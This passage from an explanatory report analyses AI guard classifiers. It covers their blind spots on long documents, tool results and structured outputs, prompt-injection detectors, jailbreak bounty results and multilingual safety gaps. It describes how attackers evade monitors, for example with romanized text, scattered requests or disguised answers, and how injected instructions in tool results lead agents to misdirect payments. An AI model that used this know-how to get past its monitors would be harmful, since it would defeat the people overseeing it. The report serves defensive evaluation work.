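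Adding the documents changed 8.4% of the guards' verdicts on assistants' replies. The researchers labelled 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were for the worse. The smaller gpt-oss model's verdicts were the second most stable on questions but the least stable on replies.

One document was enough to cause most of the changes in the guards' judgments, and using up to ten usually made little further difference. The researchers conclude that length is probably not the main cause. Their result is still consistent with dilution, because a single document is already much longer than a typical question. For example, a 15-word question makes up only 8% of the text when followed by a 170-word passage, so most of the dilution happens with the first document. Llama Guard 4 was an exception, and more of its changes were for the worse as the number of documents grew. Asking the guards to reason harder,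 or telling them that the prompt contained retrieved text, helped only slightly.

A classifier can also receive a document without judging it. AprielGuard's standard instructions for conversations limit its assessment to the last message from the user, the assistant or both. The guard can use a file pasted in several turns earlier as context, but it isn't asked to judge whether that file is harmful. It does assess the whole text of a single document submitted outside a conversation. Developers therefore need to know which part of the input a guard is supposed to judge, as well as how much it can read.

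For a fixed collection, an operator could check each document one short passage at a time when adding it, before any user is waiting, and have people review flagged documents for false alarms. When a request arrives, the classifier could judge the user's question separately, so the documents don't dilute it. Uploaded files have to be checked during the conversation, so the user has to wait. Detecting harm that arises only from combining a question with a document would still require a classifier that reads both.

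## Tool results, function calls and structured outputs

An AI agent reads text that the user didn't type, including retrieved documents and the results returned by software tools, such as a mailbox or a payment service. To use a tool, the agent makes a function call, which names the tool and supplies its arguments, the values the tool needs. Arguments and tool results are usually structured data, often in JSON, a format made of named fields.

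Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill. The agent searches the user's email, finds the bill, calls a payment tool and reports back in a fixed format that a budgeting app can read. The last column of the table applies to Amazon's configurable filters, called guardrails, as AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* describes them.

| Where text passes | In this task | Who writes it | Does the guardrail read it? |
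|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Pay this month's electricity bill" | The user | Yes |
| Tool definitions | A description of what the payment tool does | The developer | No |
| Function-call arguments | A search term, then a payee and an amount | The assistant | No |
| Tool results | The email with the bill | Often an outsider | No |
| Final answer | Fields for the status, the amount and a short note | The assistant | Yes, if it arrives as ordinary response text |

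A filter built for chat normally reads only the user's request and the assistant's response. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) includes the instructions for NVIDIA's newest guard, which tell it to judge those two things. In agentgateway, a program that routes traffic to AI models, a request guard reads the system prompt and message text by default, according to the manual *Bedrock Guardrails*. Only two types of guard can also read tool calls, and the operator has to switch that on.

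Wu, Gao and colleagues warned in *The Dark Side of Function Calling* (2024) that function calls often lacked the safety filters that providers applied to chat. Coverage now depends on the provider. AWS still leaves arguments unchecked in the set-up above, although its security blog shows developers how to add their own checks on tool arguments and results. Microsoft can filter tool calls and tool responses, according to its *Guardrails overview*, but only for agents, and both features are still in preview.

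Neither company's list has a separate entry for structured outputs. Some developers get a fixed format by having the assistant call a function whose arguments are the fields they want. AWS's guardrail would skip an answer delivered that way, so the operator would have to check it separately.

### Injection detectors on tool results

Outsiders can control part of what a tool returns by writing an email, a product review or a calendar entry. If that text contains instructions, the agent may follow them as if they came from the user, for example by sending money to someone else. This is called indirect prompt injection. Many operators try to stop it with a detector, a small classifier that reads each tool result before the agent does and drops anything suspicious.

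*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 such detectors, released between 2023 and 2026. Ten of them read at most 512 tokens at a time, which is roughly 400 English words, or fewer in JSON. Of these, Meta's three Prompt Guard models split a longer text into segments and use the highest score, while the other seven read only the first part. Of the remaining five detectors, one reads 1,024 tokens at a time and four read 2,048.

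To get tool results that were certainly harmless, Liu used two public tests of agents. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for every task, so he ran those calls without a language model and recorded the results. He then planted known attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled a result "injected" if it had changed. BIPIA, an older benchmark, plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

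The table shows false alarms at each detector's default threshold. The "caught" columns use a stricter threshold that flags 1% of the harmless items in the same test. All figures are percentages except the input limits.

| Detector | Input limit (tokens) | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 2,048 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
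| Wolf Defender | 2,048 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 512 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 512 | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Sheltron | 1,024 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| PIGuard | 512 | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 512 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with high confidence. An AgentDojo task produces about 3.5 tool results on average, and one flag is enough to stop it, so PIGuard would have blocked 60% of the harmless tasks and ProtectAI v2 69%. Testing on ordinary prose would not have revealed this problem, since ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18% of ordinary text but less than 1% of tool results.

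Formatting causes some of the false alarms. AgentDojo's results are in YAML, which labels each value with a key. When Liu removed the keys, PIGuard's false-alarm rate on a larger set of AgentDojo results fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught just as many attacks. An operator can make the same change, but even without the keys, PIGuard caught only 3% of the attacks at the stricter threshold.

False alarms are fairly predictable from one test to another. Detectors that raised many on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. For attacks caught, the correlation was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. A buyer who chose by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai, had praised PIGuard for its results on BIPIA's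 email and table tasks.

### Training overlap and the form of the input

PIGuard's public training data includes 1,116 BIPIA items, among them 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training, so it may have memorized part of the test. When Liu tested PIGuard only on attacks from the other half, its score fell only slightly, from 97.9% to 95.1%. But those attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of email and table, so the test still resembled the training data even without exact copies.

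A second comparison tests whether training on an attack's text helps a classifier catch it inside a tool result. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the tool results containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the exact attacks, but it did include instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and the classifier scored highest on both agent tests.

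Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. This is probably right but incomplete, since two detectors in the table fit it poorly. Sheltron was also trained on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only a fifth of the AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2, for which no such training is listed, caught well over half of the attacks in both agent tests, with almost no false alarms. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough public training data to check Liu's explanation, and nobody has retrained one detector on both forms of input to compare the results.

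These are also best-case figures, because Liu chose each threshold on the data he tested and took every attack from a published list, with none adapted to the detector. Apart from PIGuard, no detector caught more than 39% of BIPIA's "task-irrelevant" attacks. These ask the agent to do an unrelated but harmless job, so missing them is less serious than missing an instruction to send money.

### How a fixed format changes the text

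A program that expects certain fields will fail if the assistant adds a friendly sentence before them. Constrained decoding prevents this. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the usual method, which repeats these steps for every token:

1. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, the written definition of the format.
2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
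3. The software sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero.
4. It picks the next token from those that remain.

If m(t) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, the new probability of token t is:

p′(t) = m(t) × p(t) / Σ m(u) × p(u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Suppose the "status" field accepts only "paid" or "unpaid", and the model gives "paid" a probability of 0.3, "unpaid" 0.1 and "The" 0.6. After masking, "paid" has 0.75, "unpaid" 0.25 and "The" zero. The answer will fit the format even though the model would probably have started a sentence.

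The mask controls only the form of the output, so a free-text field can still hold any text, and a valid answer can be harmful. Geng and colleagues compared six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas. They measured speed, the range of schemas supported and accuracy on ordinary tasks, but did not study safety filters.

A filter trained on conversations is poorly suited to structured text. For example, a function call might have three fields: a former partner's phone number, the message "I'm outside your house", and an instruction to repeat it every ten minutes. Someone describing this plan in a chat would probably use words such as "scare" or "follow", but the function call contains none of them. Each field looks ordinary on its own, so a filter has to read the whole call and connect the fields to detect the harassment, much as an image guard has to connect a picture with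 its caption.

No published test seems to give guards the same harmful content both as prose and as fields, so the size of this gap is unknown. Liu's experiment with YAML keys shows that formatting alone can change a detector's scores, but it tested injected instructions. An operator could turn the fields back into a plain sentence before filtering, as with chemical names. This would take little work, but nobody seems to have measured whether it works.

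### Guards that check function calls

A guard for agents can't judge a tool call from its text alone. For example, a call that sends 500 euros is fine if the user asked for the payment, but it is theft if the agent is following instructions in an email. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained TS-Guard, which reads the user's request, everything the agent has done so far and the proposed call. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call follows an outsider's instructions, and whether the call is safe. In training, each of these judgements counted for a third of the reward.

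They tested it on individual steps from three collections of agent runs. The table gives miss rates and false-alarm rates in percent. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall. In AgentHarm, the harmful steps start with a harmful request from the user. In AgentDojo, the user asks for something innocent, and an attack in a tool result misleads the agent. ASB contains both kinds.

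| Guard | Missed, AgentHarm | Missed, ASB | Missed, AgentDojo | False alarms, AgentHarm | False alarms, ASB | False alarms, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 19 | 85 | 78 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15 | 92 | 98 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 4 | 40 | 0 | 78 | 29 | 62 |
| TS-Guard | 3 | 6 | 11 | 46 | 4 | 7 |

The two chat guards did reasonably well when the user's own words revealed the harm. When those words were innocent, Qwen3Guard caught 6 of 352 unsafe steps. GPT-4o caught all 352 but also flagged most of the safe steps, so an agent it supervised would get little done.

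TS-Guard is clearly better on ASB and AgentDojo. Its ASB result makes it look better than it is, because it trained on three of ASB's ten subject areas, though the test used the other seven. On AgentHarm, it flagged almost half of the safe steps. The paper still reports a high F1 of 90 because most steps in that set are unsafe.

ServiceNow also trained its guard on agent traffic. *AprielGuard* compares it with other guards on 4,326 simulated agent workflows, which include the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The next table compares the guards' results for unsafe content in these workflows with their results on ordinary prompts and conversations, all in percent.

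| Guard | Caught, ordinary text | Caught, agent workflows | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, agent workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 94 | 25 | 18 | 2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 90 | 28 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86 | 46 | 14 | 2 |
| AprielGuard | 89 | 77 | 11 | 2 |

This isn't a paired test, and AprielGuard's developers wrote the workflows, so its lead is probably exaggerated. But the other guards' decline is too large to dismiss, and it fits the results from ToolSafe. The false-alarm rate also depends on what the operator passes to the guard. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 71% of the workflows that contained no attack, but almost none of the harmless single tool results in Liu's tests.

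*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports another team's tests on six collections of agent runs. Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 51.8 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 40.8, with safe and unsafe runs weighted equally. A detector that reads a language model's internal states averaged 65.7 when trained on five collections and tested on the sixth. Its scores ranged from 48.3 to 89.4, so training on agent runs doesn't guarantee good results on a new kind of agent run.

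The hardest of those six for that detector was a benchmark by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe* (not the team behind LongGuard). They took successful agent runs and changed one detail in each to create 12 kinds of fault, including planted instructions, leaked personal data and invented arguments. Asked simply whether a run was safe, Llama Guard 3 caught 14% of the faulty runs and Qwen3Guard 8B 4%, while each cleared about 98% of the clean ones. Google Cloud's guardrail caught 91% but cleared only 20% of the clean runs. (These are averages over the 12 kinds of fault. The paper's own "unsafe" averages appear to include the clean runs.)

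Several of the faults are software errors, such as a missing data type, that content filters have no rules against, so the low detection rates overstate the safety problem. The rates may also be low because the models were asked a vague question. Qwen3-14B, a general model, cleared only 14% of the clean runs when it had to answer yes or no. When it could choose among broad categories of risk, it cleared 84% of them and still identified 83% of the faulty runs.

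Chen and colleagues found that a model's success on their test correlated with its skill at handling structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks. This supports the idea that many guards fail on agent traffic because they read it badly, but it doesn't prove it, since models that handle JSON well may be better at other things too. Longer runs did not lower accuracy, whereas diluting passages in long documents did.

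A guard that reads the data correctly can still misjudge a call. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes another guard that checks calls before they run, reports that the guard's remaining errors often came from giving too much weight to a sensitive tool or a suspicious context. In 79 cases the context was suspicious but the agent had handled it safely. The guard needs to work out what the user authorized and what the call would do.

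Stopping the whole task after every flag would make such errors more disruptive. Mou and colleagues instead return the guard's feedback to the agent, which can then choose another action. This reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks under injection attacks by about 10%. This method can't help when the harm comes from failing to make a call. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that current guards mainly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. An agent that pays the electricity bill but ignores the user's instruction to check for a duplicate first could pass those checks.

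## How attackers choose among channels

An attacker can put the same harmful request in typed English, a romanized message, a long document or a tool result, and only one of these has to work. A high miss rate makes a channel attractive only if the assistant can also understand the request.

### What a channel is worth

For a single attempt, a simple model is:

value = m × u

Here m is the classifier's miss rate on the channel, and u is the chance that the assistant understands a request the classifier missed and answers it usefully. The three channels are hypothetical.

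| Channel | Miss rate | Useful answer if missed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| A widely spoken language in Latin letters | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| A language with very little written text | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

The third channel has by far the highest miss rate, but it is the attacker's worst choice because the assistant barely understands the language. The most dangerous channel is one that the assistant handles well and the classifier handles badly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one reason a more capable assistant can be easier to attack is that it may understand a language that a weaker monitoring model does not.

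Averages understate this risk because attackers don't choose channels in proportion to ordinary traffic. Suppose 98% of messages are typed English, 1.5% use the second channel and 0.5% use the third. The average miss rate is then 10.9% and the average value is 5.2%. An attacker who knows the system picks the second channel and succeeds 16% of the time, about three times as often as the average value suggests.

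The attacker's best channel also determines which repairs matter. Cutting the third channel's miss rate from 90% to 10% would greatly improve a benchmark average that weights languages equally, but the attacker's best option would still be worth 16%. The same cut on the second channel would reduce that to 5%, because the attacker would switch back to typed English.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent, then:

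chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − value)^n

After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40% for typed English, 83% for the second channel and 37% for the third. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that recognizes a request once will probably recognize it again in other words. In the extreme case, a channel always works for 16% of requests and never for the rest, so repeating a request gains nothing.

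The operator can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose it closes an account at the third flag. The chance of a success before then is:

1 − ((1 − m) / (1 − m + value))^3

That gives 15% for typed English, 51% for the second channel and 67% for the third. The third channel is now the attacker's best choice, because an attacker whose request is missed but gets a useless answer can try again. The 67% is probably too high, since an assistant that can't read a language still won't be able to read it on the tenth attempt. Still, an operator that relies on closing accounts should worry more about very high miss rates than the simple product suggests.

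Some harmful projects need many correct answers, which favours the defender. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers, model a scientific process in which every step has to succeed. With an unguarded assistant, they assume a 95% chance per step. With the classifiers, they assume that the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, and that half the detail gives a 50% chance:

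0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the process falls from 7.7% to about 1 in 470,000. The researchers call the model illustrative, and its main weakness is the assumption that nobody recovers from a bad step. Someone with enough expertise to recognize a wrong answer can ask again, so the model fits novices better than trained scientists. It doesn't apply to harms that need only one good answer, such as a convincing scam message.

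### The model and the Bangla results

Kabir and colleagues' study of Bangla allows a partial test because it compared six assistants' answers to the same prompts in both scripts. In the table, "harmful help" is the percentage of harmful and severe prompts that got a harmful answer when no filter was used. "Proper replies to insults" is the percentage of merely offensive prompts that got the useful or safe reply the researchers wanted.

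| Assistant | Harmful help, Bangla script | Harmful help, romanized | Proper replies to insults, Bangla script | Proper replies to insults, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 32.0 | 17.8 | 71.0 | 25.2 |
| TigerLLM | 39.8 | 21.9 | 75.8 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 37.2 | 40.5 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3 | 41.1 | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 53.0 | 84.7 | 83.8 |

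Command A+ and TigerLLM gave much less harmful help when Bangla prompts were romanized. They also stopped replying properly to the offensive prompts, so they had probably failed to understand the text rather than become more careful. Command A+ also had the largest rise in miss rate as a classifier when text was romanized. An attacker would do better with Bangla script against an assistant that understands romanized text poorly. The other four models understood both forms about equally well, and all of them gave more harmful help when prompts were romanized.

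The better script for an attacker depends on both the assistant and the filter. With PolyGuard in front of the assistants, average harmful help rose only from 19.6% in Bangla script to 22.5% in Latin letters, even though PolyGuard's miss rate was nearly twice as high in Latin letters. With Llama Guard 3, which flags romanized text more readily, average harmful help fell from 27.5% to 19.3%.

The results also show that u in the model has to be measured only on the requests the classifier missed. PolyGuard missed 33% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, and the assistants gave harmful help on 36% of the harmful and severe ones. Multiplying the two rates predicts 12%, well below the 19.6% that Kabir and colleagues found, so PolyGuard must have missed more than half of the prompts that got harmful help. This fits Karne's finding that monitors mostly catch what the assistant already refuses.

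Kabir and colleagues used language models to judge whether an answer gave harmful help, which doesn't establish that the help was correct. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy more directly, on a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right when asked normally. It got 49% and 32.3% under two methods of getting past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, where guessing would give 25%. Evasion can therefore remove most of the assistant's ability, but the loss varies a lot between methods, and the researchers expect attackers to look for methods that preserve more of it.

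### Anthropic's testing record

For the first paper, Sharma and colleagues gave outside testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets an assistant to answer nearly any question in a subject. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six.

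That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for real use. The result is good evidence that classifiers can resist determined testers, but it does not show that they can do so at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, for instance with answers that earned points by being long. Sharma and colleagues conclude that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component", which here was the grading rather than the filter. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

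In the later tests, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and paid up to $35,000. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
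| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system, which took 30 hours to find. No tester found a method that got answers to all eight questions. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is too few to show that this system is better than the two above it. But the three systems that judge the exchange as a whole had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design. This is decent evidence for joint checking, although the systems protected different assistants and some of the questions changed during the testing.

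Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that the paid testers had missed, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools to do it.

The older design was vulnerable to two broad kinds of attack. In one, attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and the assistant put it back together. In the other, the assistant's answer was disguised to look harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request.

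Checking the request and reply together helps with both. When the request explains how the answer is disguised, the disguise no longer hides it from the classifier. A request scattered in pieces often becomes recognizable once the assistant starts to reassemble it. Anthropic didn't need a new kind of training for this, because its existing input classifier worked well when it also received the reply.

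Joint checking explains little of the drop in refusals since the first paper, because the older design already refused only 0.073% of production traffic in the version Anthropic later ran.

### Differences between subjects and providers

An attacker can change the language or format of a request but usually not its subject, since a phishing email wouldn't help someone who wants a pathogen. How well a system's classifiers handle each subject therefore determines which attackers it stops.

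The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies widely. Its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributes the difference to companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers for particular subjects.

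These times are rough measures of one expert team's effort against all of a system's safeguards, not just its classifiers. They still differ so much that it is risky to generalize from Anthropic's results on weapons questions to fraud or harassment. Cybersecurity may now be better protected than it was in those tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

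Attackers can also change providers. Davies reports that recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. A determined attacker who meets a strong filter at one company may therefore move to another, which limits how much any single company can prevent.

### Testers and real offenders

Hired testers only partly resemble offenders. Anthropic told its testers how the system worked and which of their answers had passed, information most offenders would never get. But testers could collect their payment for answers with half the detail and had no reason to go further, and a well-funded group could spend far more time. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers represent only some of the possible adversaries.

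In one of the biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, a request about chikungunya came as a grant application, which suggests that some people of concern rely on a respectable purpose rather than an unusual channel. But these cases are weak evidence about which channels offenders prefer, because a company can report only the misuse it detects and would miss anyone who had found a channel its classifiers can't read.

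### Closing, restricting or checking the output

An operator can close a channel. Anthropic trained the input classifier in its first paper to block messages that try to set up a coded way of communicating, whatever their subject. This makes sense because the classifier no longer has to decode the hidden content, and few people need a private code to talk to an assistant. Closing a language is much harder to justify. Refusing all romanized Bangla would remove a weak channel but also shut out people who type that way every day.

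A second option is to restrict a channel or a whole model to vetted users. The Decoder notes that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small group, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Vetting reduces the number of people who can exploit a classifier's misses and makes it harder for someone whose account is closed to get another, though it doesn't lower the miss rate. It suits specialized uses, such as laboratory data files, better than everyday ones, such as writing in Tamil, for which an operator can't reasonably require credentials.

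The third option is to check the output regardless of the input. A harmful request in an unfamiliar script does no damage unless the assistant answers it, and the answer may be in a form the classifier handles well. Sharma and colleagues tested this layer on a random tenth of their testers' prompts. With only the assistant's own training as a defense, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

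Output checks can also come too late. In a separate test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 produced harmful content before the output classifier stopped them. If the request and answer are both in a language or notation the classifier handles poorly, the operator has to convert the answer before checking it, as with chemical strings, or limit the assistant to replying in a form the classifier handles well.

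All three options depend on the operator controlling the system. The UK AI Security Institute notes that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its monitoring models and cheaply remove its trained refusals. An attacker who can do that doesn't need to look for a weak channel, although the model may be less capable than the best closed ones.

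## Whether the gaps shrink as models improve

Most guard models are built on language models, which keep getting better at foreign languages, images and speech. A guard built on a newer base model might therefore handle Tamil or a voice recording better without any safety work on either. But a model might also understand a kind of input well and still fail to apply its safety rules to it until developers train it on safe and unsafe examples in that form. Operators would then have to pay for data in every language and format instead of waiting for the next version.

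Each view already has some evidence. OmniGuard recognized unsafe images almost as well when its developers left images out of its safety training, which fits the inheritance view. The small Bangla classifier fits the training view. Its base model had been trained on romanized text, but the classifier did badly on romanized prompts when its safety training included no romanized examples.

*All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety benchmark, found that widely used assistants were much less safe outside English and called for more safety training in other languages. But it also found that changing ChatGPT's instructions, without retraining, cut unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42%. That result fits the inheritance view better, because the model evidently already had much of the ability it needed.

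### The re-analysis of MultiJail

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Stanford, where Zhang and colleagues ran the 315 harmful prompts of the MultiJail benchmark in ten languages. Their 61 configurations are 16 assistants, most of them at several settings for how random the output is. As a reminder, their equation is:

P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The table works through one prompt. The values are invented, though δ and τ are close to typical sizes in the study.

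| Term | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | The assistant's general safety | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| δ | This assistant's adjustment for the language | 0 | −0.3 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to refuse in English | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| γ | How hard the language is for all assistants | 0 | 0.2 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0.5 |
| | Chance of a safe answer, if α = 2 | 95% | 73% |

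Without the prompt-specific gap τ, the chance in Swahili would be 88%. A better grasp of Swahili should mainly reduce γ and δ. It would reduce τ less if τ comes from a bad translation or an idea that is foreign to Swahili speakers.

To separate γ from τ, the researchers used 40 prompts as fixed points because their difficulty barely changed between languages. This works less well if the difficulty of many prompts shifts in the same direction. In a simulation where half the prompts were harder outside English, 60% of the chosen fixed points were wrong, which is worse than picking at random.

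Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, but this finding is narrower than the count suggests because different settings of one assistant behave alike. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones, with none of the 36 from OpenAI or Google. Counted by assistant, 6 of 16 were least safe in English. DeepSeek gave harmful answers to only about 3% of prompts overall, so its weaker safety in English probably matters little in practice.

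The reversal is large for Grok, whose versions without a reasoning step gave harmful answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The Bengali figure is still higher than the overall rate of any configuration from the other four companies. A language gap can therefore disappear because English is badly protected, without any improvement for Bengali speakers.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on part of XSafety and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. They take this as a sign that the reversal isn't specific to one benchmark. However, the second group includes eight OpenAI configurations that weren't in the first, and it has eight fewer Grok configurations. Which assistants are least safe in English therefore depends a good deal on the prompts. Still, *All Languages Matter* found the opposite pattern with the same benchmark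 in 2023, so something has changed for many assistants, though the comparison can't show whether they became safer in other languages or less safe in English.

Failure to understand the prompts explains little of Grok's reversal. Even in Javanese, the worst case, only 4% of its replies showed that it hadn't understood. After a correction for this, its rate of harmful answers in English was still 6 to 10 percentage points higher than in Javanese, Swahili or Bengali.

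Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, but one prompt about stealing a car accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. The Bengali version is about warming up a car instead, and the automatic judge labeled 57% of the replies unsafe. Some of those replies may have answered the mistranslated question.

Cultural differences probably matter too, since native speakers found them in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with large gaps. The language and the kind of harm together explain only 8% of the variation in τ. Most of these gaps are therefore specific to individual prompts, so they are hard to fix by adding more general data in a language. They are also more common in languages with little data. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts that were not fixed points were harder than expected from the language's general difficulty, compared with 17 to 27% in most of the other languages.

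Other results favour the inheritance view, and suggest that much of an assistant's safety carries over between kinds of request and between languages. Assistants that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. When the researchers fitted the equation without any results for one language, it still ranked a safe response in that language above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time.

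Newer assistants were not consistently safer, however. GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful answers peaked at 4.2%, against 6.6% for the older GPT-4o mini. But Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 4.4%, against 2.3% for Claude 3 Haiku, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash reached 11.8%, against 3.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The randomness settings explain at most about one percentage point of these differences. A cautious older model may also look safer than it is, because 14% of MultiJail's prompts are harmless or nearly so, and refusing them counts as safe.

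These findings cover only what assistants refuse. The study did not test a separate classifier, and providers' own filters blocked fewer than 1% of Grok's prompts in the four languages where researchers counted blocked prompts. An assistant may be as safe in Swahili as in English even if the classifier screening its prompts catches nothing in Swahili.

### A joint test by government institutes

Government AI institutes have also compared languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the work, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The tests used about 700 prompts in most languages, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent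 crime, other crime and attempts to override the model's instructions. A language model judged each answer, but human annotators made the final decision.

Every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training data. In five languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then partial or suggestive harmful instructions. An evaluator who read only the first sentence would record these answers as refusals.

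The test is an imperfect measure of safety because it counted an answer as acceptable only if it was relevant as well as safe. Harmless nonsense could therefore lower a language's score, and nonsense was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The reported results also come from a single run per language, and with only 100 prompts covering several kinds of harm, small differences between those kinds could be due to chance.

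A single test of two older models can't reveal a trend, so someone would have to repeat it on newer ones. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenya's institute had a more limited role: it annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The paper found no record that Kenya had a right to do so. If that is typical, the countries with the most reason to check whether the gap is shrinking for their languages will depend on others to check it.

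### Older and newer guards on the same tests

The simplest way to check whether the gaps shrink for guard models is to compare two generations from one developer. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 appear in several of the same tests, including RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark that Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lost in Localization*. The long-text figures come from LongGuard, by Chen and colleagues, and the image figures come from *SingGuard*. All figures are percentages or F1 scores out of 100.

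| Test | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| RabakBench, Chinese (F1) | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| RabakBench, Tamil (F1) | 46.8 | 73.8 |
| PolyGuard's benchmark, Arabic prompts (F1) | 64.1 | 58.2 |
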